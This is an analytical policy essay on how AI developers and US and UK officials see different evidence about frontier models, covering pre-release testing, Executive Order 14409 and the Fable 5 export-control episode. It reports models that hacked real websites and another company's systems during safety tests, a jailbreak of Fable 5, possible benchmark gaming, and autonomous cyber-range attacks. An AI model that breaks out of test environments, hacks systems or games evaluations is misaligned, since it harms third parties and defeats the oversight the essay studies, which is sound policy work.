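Outsiders learned of Mythos by accident, when Fortune (2026) found a draft announcement in a data leak in March. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing its most capable model so far. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), the company gave access to a handful of large technology and Wall Street firms in April, and in late May it planned to release models of that level to everyone within weeks. The public got Fable 5 in early June, about ten weeks after the leak,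 so an official who judged AI by what was on sale would have been at least that far behind.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or about a month of ordinary progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects the company hadn't bothered to give it the general skills that a product needs. If he is right, a general index will understate the abilities of the models that do most to speed up AI research.

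Companies have commercial reasons as well as safety reasons to hold a model back. A model that can do researchers' work may be worth more inside the company than on the market, and selling it would let competitors use it too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons a company might not even describe such a model. Rivals could learn from figures on how the company divides its computing power that a new training run has begun, and an admission that models work for long periods without human review could draw regulators' attention. Companies can have these ordinary commercial motives for secrecy without having done anything wrong.

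Governments see evidence earlier in other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. With AI, most legal duties begin at release, when a model may already have helped to build its successor.

Developers also know how they made a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. An official who can't find out whether a developer did this has to judge the danger from the finished model's behaviour, which is harder.

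Still, developers know less than officials might assume, and for some risks, perhaps nobody has collected the evidence that officials lack. Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. During one of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 instances and hacked real websites in three of them. The company discovered this only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

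### What governments keep to themselves

A developer can study a foreign competitor's released models and papers, but has little way of knowing what the competitor has kept private. Intelligence agencies may have that information. In December 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret material on China's AI work with leading American developers. The report, quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), describes this as an apparent break with a long-standing policy against spy agencies giving private companies foreign trade secrets that would help them compete. Before the briefings, developers and officials could disagree about how close China was without having seen the same material.

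Officials and developers also see different evidence of theft. The NSA says foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In April the White House said it planned to tell developers what it knew about Chinese distillation campaigns, including the tactics (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency publicly warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). A company can see suspicious patterns in its own customers' requests, while an agency is better placed to learn who is behind them.

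Officials may have less secret evidence than developers imagine. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). When an official hints at classified reasons for a decision, the company affected can't tell whether the official has strong evidence or hardly any.

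In June 2026 the government cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models entirely. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complains that weeks later no official notice had explained why the restrictions began or ended. He adds that weaker models on sale since October 2025 had the same vulnerability that reportedly prompted the order. In his view the government couldn't tell a new danger from an old flaw in a more powerful product. Officials might have had further evidence that they never published, in which case neither the company nor the public could learn from the episode which abilities the government considers dangerous.

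### Different things to watch

Developers pay close attention to benchmarks and to the speed of their own research. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026, up from a few per cent a year earlier. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. People often misjudge their own productivity, and METR had already recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers for Anthropic's staff surveys. Still, someone who has seen a year of work shrink to a few months will naturally expect further speedups.

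Officials mostly see AI through its effects on the country, such as jobs, growth, adoption by businesses and accidents, which appear much later than the capabilities that cause them. Suppose a company has a model in January that can do a certain office job. The company releases it in July, the typical employer takes a year to reorganise around it, and the employment figures come out a month after that. Officials see the change 19 months after the developer did. By then the developer may have built several newer models and may not understand why nobody in government is worried.

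The delay doesn't make the official's measures worse. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped its index of AI capabilities. A developer who looks only at the index could expect mass unemployment far too early.

Accidents get officials' attention faster than research results do. In February 2026, insiders' warnings about models that help to build themselves got almost no attention from the White House or Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Anthropic then announced that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system, and by June the White House was restricting access to individual models. Officials can understand a threat to computer networks without accepting any theory about where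 AI is going.

### Why officials discount what developers say

Developers benefit when investors believe their claims about AI progress and regulators doubt them, which complicates the simplest remedy, having developers tell officials what they know. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. OpenAI did both in one announcement in September, saying that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and would soon be on general release, with the most dangerous abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

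Developers may overstate what a model can do and understate the harm it can cause. Their warnings are ambiguous, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* observes that both companies kept issuing warnings while they released bigger models and prepared to sell shares. The warnings may still have been sincere, since Anthropic's chief executive was asking for binding regulation in the same week, which he would be unlikely to do only for the share price.

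How much should an official believe? Bayes' rule gives the answer for any piece of evidence. Let p be the official's belief before seeing the evidence, t the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, and f the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Then:

new belief = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

An official might think there is a 20% chance that a model has some capability, such as designing a working cyberattack on a power grid. Suppose developers would announce the capability 90% of the time if the model had it and 60% of the time if it didn't, because they had misread a test or wanted to impress investors. After an announcement, the official should raise that estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. If the evidence were instead a positive result from an independent test that detects the capability 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the estimate should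 rise to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the official's estimate depends on how often the evidence would appear if the model lacked the capability.

| What the official learns | Chance if true (t) | Chance if false (f) | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces the capability | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The company announces nothing | 10% | 40% | 6% |
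| An independent test finds the capability | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| An independent test does not find it | 10% | 95% | 3% |
| A test the company has learned to game finds it | 90% | 30% | 43% |

As the second row shows, if developers nearly always announce a result when they have one, their silence is stronger evidence than their announcements. But that assumes they have no reason to keep quiet, and with internal models they have several. If secrecy reduced the chance of a true announcement from 90% to 60%, the official would learn nothing from either an announcement or silence, and their belief would stay at 20%.

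Announcements also do little to settle disagreements, so two sensible people can listen to the same company for years and still disagree. If the official starts at 20% and a colleague starts at 60%, an announcement moves them to 27% and 69%, which widens the gap slightly, from 40 points to 42. After a positive independent test, they are at 82% and 96%, only 14 points apart.

If five developers each made the claim, their errors probably wouldn't be independent, because they share investors, methods and a stake in the industry's reputation. Belief in the claim should then be around 27%. If their errors were independent, it would rise to about two-thirds.

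A high false-alarm rate makes the test less useful. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warns in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers could game the benchmarks regulators rely on. Gaming produces false alarms when the company wants to advertise an ability, as in the last row of the table, but it would make the test miss a dangerous ability the company wants to hide.

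The tester needs to be independent of the White House as well as the developers. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office. If the White House wanted a particular result, that might be as much of a problem as a company wanting one.

Companies can make their statements more believable by doing something that would lose them money if the statements were false. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is better evidence than a press release because a delay costs a company sales, though OpenAI announced a broad release within about three weeks. Resigning can lose an employee money too. Fortune (2026) reported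 that a researcher who left Anthropic in September said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He had given up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of its staff.

Mathematics is the exception, because anyone with enough training can check a proof without trusting the people who supplied it, so f is close to zero whatever the company's motives. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should have persuaded even a very suspicious official that an unreleased model could do first-rate mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could run a company or could safely be left unsupervised with a laboratory's computers.

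### When officials have nobody else to ask

Officials who distrust developers may learn too little from them, while officials with no other source may rely on them too much and gradually come to see AI as they do. Ursula von der Leyen's remark about human reasoning, for example, relied partly on company heads' predictions. Alfred Kahn's warning about regulators and the companies they oversee applies to beliefs as well as favours.

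Agreement among developers is weaker evidence than it looks. Salvaggio argues that people who work on AGI are self-selected, because few would train for a career they thought impossible or undesirable. An official who hears the same forecast at three companies has heard it from three groups of people selected for believing it. If a think-tank briefing and a consultant's report then repeat the companies' claims, the five sources may amount to only one independent piece of evidence.

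Officials can also come to depend on developers for the scales used to measure risk. Bailey wants agencies to have continuous access to models before release, and he names a draft scale for scoring the severity of AI risks as the technical core of a national standard. Anthropic wrote the draft with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale may be a good one, and few people outside those companies could have written it. But a company that helps define "severe" has some influence over every later finding that its own model's risks are not severe.

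The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The large developers had read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Comments on the framework would therefore have come mainly from the companies it covers, and independent researchers had no chance to point out mistakes.

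Outside reviewers can correct a company's account if they get access. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not object to how the company presented its evidence, but said that on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. A legislator with only the company's report would have seen the rating but could not easily have told how much it depended on judgement.

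There is little direct evidence of how far American officials have adopted the developers' outlook. The administration that tried to drive Anthropic out of defence work was clearly not deferring to the company, but an official can dislike a company and still believe what it says about how fast AI is improving. Believing that a company's technology will decide the next war is also a good reason to try to control it.

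### Ignorance or sound doubt

Sceptics deny that officials who expect slower progress are missing anything. Salvaggio argued in March 2025 that investment in AI companies depends on the promise of AGI, and that claims such as AI getting ten times better every six to nine months have no real statistical meaning. He also distinguished engineering from science. A chatbot that writes well, like a bridge that bears weight, shows that its design works, but it doesn't confirm its builders' wider theories, including the theory that the chatbot is a step towards general intelligence.

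Events since then have weakened the case for doubting what AI can do now. They have done less to weaken the argument about extrapolation, since a sceptic might have predicted a model like the one that proves theorems but fails Epoch AI's employee standard. An official who expects AGI to arrive late may have accepted this argument after careful reading, or may not have tried a chatbot since 2023, and the forecast alone isn't enough to tell which.

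Factual questions would help to separate scepticism from outdated knowledge. Researchers could ask officials what released models can already do, using tasks where the answer is known. An official who answers correctly and still expects slow progress is a sceptic, while one whose answers fit the models of two years ago is out of date. Developers should take the same quiz, with added questions about how many businesses use AI beyond trials and what has happened to employment in jobs exposed to AI, because they may be missing facts too.

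A stronger method is an experiment in which researchers take a group of officials with security clearances and show a randomly chosen half independent test results for unreleased models. If those officials' forecasts then move towards the developers', lack of information was part of the cause. If the forecasts hardly move, the officials either distrust the tests or doubt that the abilities matter much outside a laboratory, and the researchers can ask which. The briefing should include disappointing results as well as impressive ones, because officials who raise their forecasts after good results but never lower them after bad ones may have adopted the developers' outlook.

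Developers' past claims could largely show whether this distrust is justified. Someone could count how many of the capabilities announced over several years held up under outside testing. The official in the example was right to be unimpressed if about 27 in 100 did, but too suspicious if 80 in 100 did. Testers can also check a test's reliability by running it on older models known to lack the ability and counting the false alarms. If it gives only five in 100, developers' marketing is no longer a good reason for an official to treat the test like a press release.

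## Government testing before release

CAISI in the United States and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both government bodies, independently test frontier models, often before public release. Their tests could persuade an official who distrusts developers' announcements, and they let officials and developers discuss the same model's results on the same tasks. What officials and developers can conclude from the tests depends on which version of the model the developer provides, what the testers try and who may read the findings.

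### From agreement to release

Testing starts with an agreement, because the testers rely on the company to hand over its model. The two sides must settle who will have access, how the testers will protect the company's secrets and what they may publish. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

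The company then provides access and decides whether to switch off the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. With the safeguards off, testers learn what the model could do for someone who got round them or stole the weights. They need a separate test with the safeguards on to learn how hard they are to get round, and a good result on one test doesn't make up for skipping the other.

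Testers give the model a set of tasks. To test hacking skills, UK AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the model has to attack without human help. The model must plan the attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover when one fails. Testers repeat the exercise several times because a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

The developer can dispute the findings, fix a fault, strengthen the safeguards or limit who gets the model. It then decides whether to release the model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July after negotiating with the government, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios.

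Testing and release can happen quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, and UK AISI published its results on 1 December. OpenAI said it launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who wanted more, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test may have contributed to those changes, but OpenAI had its own reasons for caution after its August warning about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The four days between the end of testing and the launch also left little time for anyone outside the company to try the new safeguards.

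### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. UK AISI, set up in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Office within a Commerce Department agency; voluntary agreements | Research body within a ministry; developers' cooperation |
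| Staff | About 30 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Budget | About $30 million in total since 2024 | Roughly ten times as much |
| Access | Pre-release agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Tests models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards |
| Work done | More than 40 evaluations | More than 30 frontier systems in its first two years |
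| Publication | Officials ordered a pause in June 2026 | Publishes results and test conditions |

The American staffing and budget figures come from *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The counts of past work are not comparable, because one system may go through several evaluations. But the gap in resources is clear enough, and the country with most of the frontier developers has the smaller testing body.

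CAISI is also politically weaker. The commerce secretary can remove its leaders at will, and Rasser notes that its remit has changed with each administration. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to handle the security side of AI. UK AISI also answers to a minister, so a later government could reverse the policy that lets it publish freely.

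### What officials learned from Zero Energy

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

UK AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, built with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. UK AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but did not do so in Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on the range.

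| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on the Zero Energy range is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would match its 12 successes in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Officials also learned that the newer model was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor, and that both models did original security research, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

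It is harder to say what the model could do to a real company. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the runs don't show whether the model could avoid detection or keep its access once someone noticed. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the model fewer ways in but also less to search through.

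More importantly, a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The error also affects how well the test supports OpenAI's rating. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. UK AISI considers its results support for the rating. They bear mainly on the second condition, though an attack that begins with a foothold is not quite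 "from start to finish".

UK AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the results don't show how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use. UK AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". They may understate the models' abilities because UK AISI measured only what the models did in one environment. The results may also understate the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

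Officials also cannot tell from Zero Energy whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors, because UK AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on it. The range is already becoming less useful. UK AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but a model solved it on first use. Testers can compare models that always solve it only by time and cost, so they now need another range, and developers release new models faster than UK AISI built this one.

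A single range also covers only one kind of danger. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes other tests, in which the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. These results appeared at the end of September, after GPT-6 Astra's release.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

The American process developed quickly after Mythos Preview. CAISI made three new agreements within a month, but the Commerce Department took down a page announcing them shortly after posting it. The Cairo Review sees this as a sign of how sensitive the matter was inside the administration. In the same month, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a security review that he compared to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

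The executive order that followed was much milder, but it still nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft on 20 May to watch President Trump sign it the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary reviews would become licensing in practice, slow American developers and hand China the lead. Trump publicly gave a similar reason, that he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead.

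Some of the president's supporters wanted more regulation. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was close to the mildest step a government could take. They accepted that it had drawbacks, including a delay for companies that took part, but warned that without a settled process the White House would have to improvise under pressure when a threat arrived. Trump signed a slightly different version on 2 June, with a review window of up to 30 days instead of the 90 in the leaked draft.

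### The text of Executive Order 14409

Most of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, a short section on testing, gave agencies 60 days to do two things.

First, they had to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, as appropriate, other defence officials. The order doesn't call for a decision on whether a covered model is safe to release.

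Second, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The two sides can also choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

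News reports often describe the 30 days more loosely. Breaking Defense (2026) places them before publication, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* refers to previews before public release. The difference can be large. Suppose a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order's wording, the government could have access from 1 September. If the 30 days ran before public release, the government would have to wait until 1 November, a month after the partners got the model.

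The wording also leaves gaps. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still comply with the order. It is unclear when the government's period would start if a company skipped the partners and released its model directly to everyone. A model that a company never releases to anyone, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2, would have no release date to count back from, although the company could still ask whether the model was covered.

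The order also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. It does not mention CAISI, which had the testing agreements, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it notable that an intelligence agency has the lead over a civilian one, and warns that foreign developers may hesitate to submit their models to that agency.

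Section 3 rules out using any of these measures to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but ten days later the same administration required a licence for two new models.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the week after the order. It also had Mythos 5, a version with stronger hacking abilities, for selected users. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble that began when security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Bessent.

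On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed an export licence to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. The order came 17 days after Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of improvisation, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented.

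Customers had no notice either. One of them, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no law allowed the directive. It told the court that losing the models threatened its survival.

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, including some that defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and users got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

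Among its concessions, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses, Fortune (2026) reports. Fable 5 also returned slightly less capable at some tasks. Some routine work, including coding and debugging, now went to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026).

### Three accounts of the weakness

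The government has never published its technical case. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which cited national security. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Most public information about the government's view comes from Anthropic, which said officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

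Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The changes it made before the model's return suggest there was something to fix, but it might equally have made them only to get the model back.

Outside accounts mostly criticise the process. Bailey argued that weaker models already on sale had the same vulnerability. Rasser points out that it is still unclear whether any third party checked Amazon's claim, or whether Anthropic had a fair chance to answer it. He also considers Amazon a competitor, though it supplies Anthropic with computing power. According to the Cairo Review, several agencies were probably involved, perhaps including the NSA, and officials may have had secret evidence of Chinese access to Mythos, though this is unlikely to have been the main reason.

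There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. A source familiar with the events told Axios that the government might not have used export controls if such a method had existed. Anthropic and other companies have since drafted a severity scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the scale includes a standard definition of a "universal jailbreak" and covers how developers should respond.

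Rasser proposes a scale that links each level of severity to a response.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to someone misusing the model | Conditional release, narrower access, more logging |
| High-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies |

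Anthropic's account would put Fable 5 in the first row, whereas the government acted as if it belonged in the last. A scale would have shown what they disagreed about, and a tester could then have checked which side was right. If the same trick worked on older models and gave users about as much help, the weakness added little danger and a patch would have been enough. If it gave anyone with the right prompt access to Mythos-level hacking, strong measures would have been reasonable. CAISI could have run this comparison because it already had a testing agreement with Anthropic.

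An agreed scale would also have made it easier to choose a moderate response. The government could have asked for closer monitoring, or for limits on security-related requests, while everyone else kept using the model. But officials who wanted to punish Anthropic, which was in court with the Pentagon at the time, could have ignored the scale or exaggerated the finding. The scale would restrain such officials only if someone independent did the measuring.

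### The framework since August

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the three companies and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group, which included staff from the chipmaker Nvidia and discussed open-source models.

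The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which the White House still decided not to publish. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that outsiders therefore couldn't tell who the trusted partners were or whether they included any foreign government. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials gave no immediate details of how they would measure models or report the results.

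The NSA has taken a central role in the testing. At the end of August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of frontier models the government sees before release, or whether the companies that stay away have the most to hide.

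Testing a dangerous model can itself cause harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August, Meta became the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. UK AISI kept internet access off throughout its Zero Energy runs. In October, CISA, the NSA and other agencies published guidance on keeping models inside their test environments. The guidance, which also recommends independent testing, is voluntary too, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

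### Classified and published results

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A realistic hacking test may use unpatched flaws in real software, and publishing it would help attackers. Companies could also game a test if they knew its tasks. If a threshold were public, foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA most.

None of these reasons requires hiding the scores or the test conditions. The public knows about the setup error in Zero Energy because UK AISI disclosed it, so readers can allow for it when judging the result. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, only a few officials could notice it. The developer might too, but the government shares assessments with the developer only "as appropriate". Outside reviewers couldn't estimate how often the test gives false alarms.

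Secrecy also affects competition. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and that they had no chance to comment publicly on the criteria. Large companies can ask officials in meetings. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes a document known only to a select group of companies. A small developer outside that group would have to decide whether to join the scheme without having read it. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, objects that the public will never learn the reasoning behind any decision. The Federation of American Scientists has a different political outlook, but its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

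UK AISI's practice seems the better default. The tester can keep dangerous tasks private while publishing the score, the number of runs, the state of the safeguards and anything that went wrong. This adds little security risk and gives legislators, allied governments and smaller developers much of the evidence that the company and the testers have. Criminals might learn which model to use, but developers' launch announcements already give them a good idea.

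### Voluntary and compulsory access

Voluntary testing has worked better than one might expect. OpenAI let a foreign government's testers use its strongest model with the safeguards off, and the testers published results that many companies would have preferred to keep quiet. A law could force a developer to hand over a model, but a willing developer can also lend engineers, explain odd behaviour and supply early versions, and that help would be harder to compel.

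American developers are not entirely free to refuse, though. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation, whatever the order's wording. After what happened to Fable 5, a company that refused would take a considerable risk. Sacks feared that a voluntary system would become a licensing system, and this informal pressure has made it somewhat more like one.

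A law can set deadlines for the government, require written reasons and let a company appeal. Informal pressure has none of these limits, so it is odd that opponents of regulation often prefer the voluntary arrangement. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called the back-channel alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". In June, Anthropic lost both models for 18 days even though testing was not compulsory.

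Requiring every frontier developer to submit its models would also keep American companies from gaining an advantage by refusing. Under a voluntary system, a company that gives the government 30 days to test a model may release it later than a rival that gives none. Chinese developers that publish their weights would still be outside the compulsory system, and longer reviews would help them more.

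Any compulsory system would need far more testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute notes that companies recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if each model spent 90 days in review, as the May draft allowed, about six would be in review at any time, or one for every five people at CAISI. A 30-day review would reduce that to about two models, with 15 people each. Both ratios assume that CAISI's staff do nothing else, but staff also need time to build tests, and UK AISI took five months to build one range.

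### A statutory review agency

Rasser wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency with legal powers. It would review frontier models for 30 days before release, have outside evaluators check its work and publish written findings. Much of the review would overlap with testing that developers already do, so he expects it to add less delay than it seems. The agency would get about $100 million a year, slightly less than Anthropic spends on computing in a day. It could pay salaries above the usual federal scale and borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories.

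For an urgent threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then order a temporary measure, which would lapse unless the agency reached a written decision within 30 days. Seventy-two hours is too short to evaluate a model from scratch, but Rasser argues that the agency would only need to test one claim against results it already had from the ordinary review.

On this timetable, the agency would have reached a first judgement on Amazon's report by about 14 June. Its final decision could have come in mid-July, two weeks after the government actually lifted the controls. The proposal might not have been faster, but the temporary measure could have been much narrower than switching off both models worldwide, and Anthropic would have received reasons it could challenge in court.

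The main objection is that companies might capture the agency, or a president might use it against them. To prevent this, Rasser would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, impose conflict-of-interest rules, use several competing evaluators and fund it from the federal budget instead of industry fees. He claims that the risk of capture would be "strictly less" than under the present system, in which an outcome can depend on which chief executive can call which cabinet secretary. That claim is too strong. A captured agency with power over every release could do more damage than a captured cabinet secretary, because its decisions would look impartial. Fixed terms may also protect its leaders less than he hopes, because Supreme Court rulings since 2020 have made it easier for presidents to remove the heads of such agencies.

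Still, his safeguards would make abuse easier to detect. In June, courts, journalists and competitors had no public technical finding to examine. If an agency had to publish its unclassified findings, other testers could try to repeat its results.

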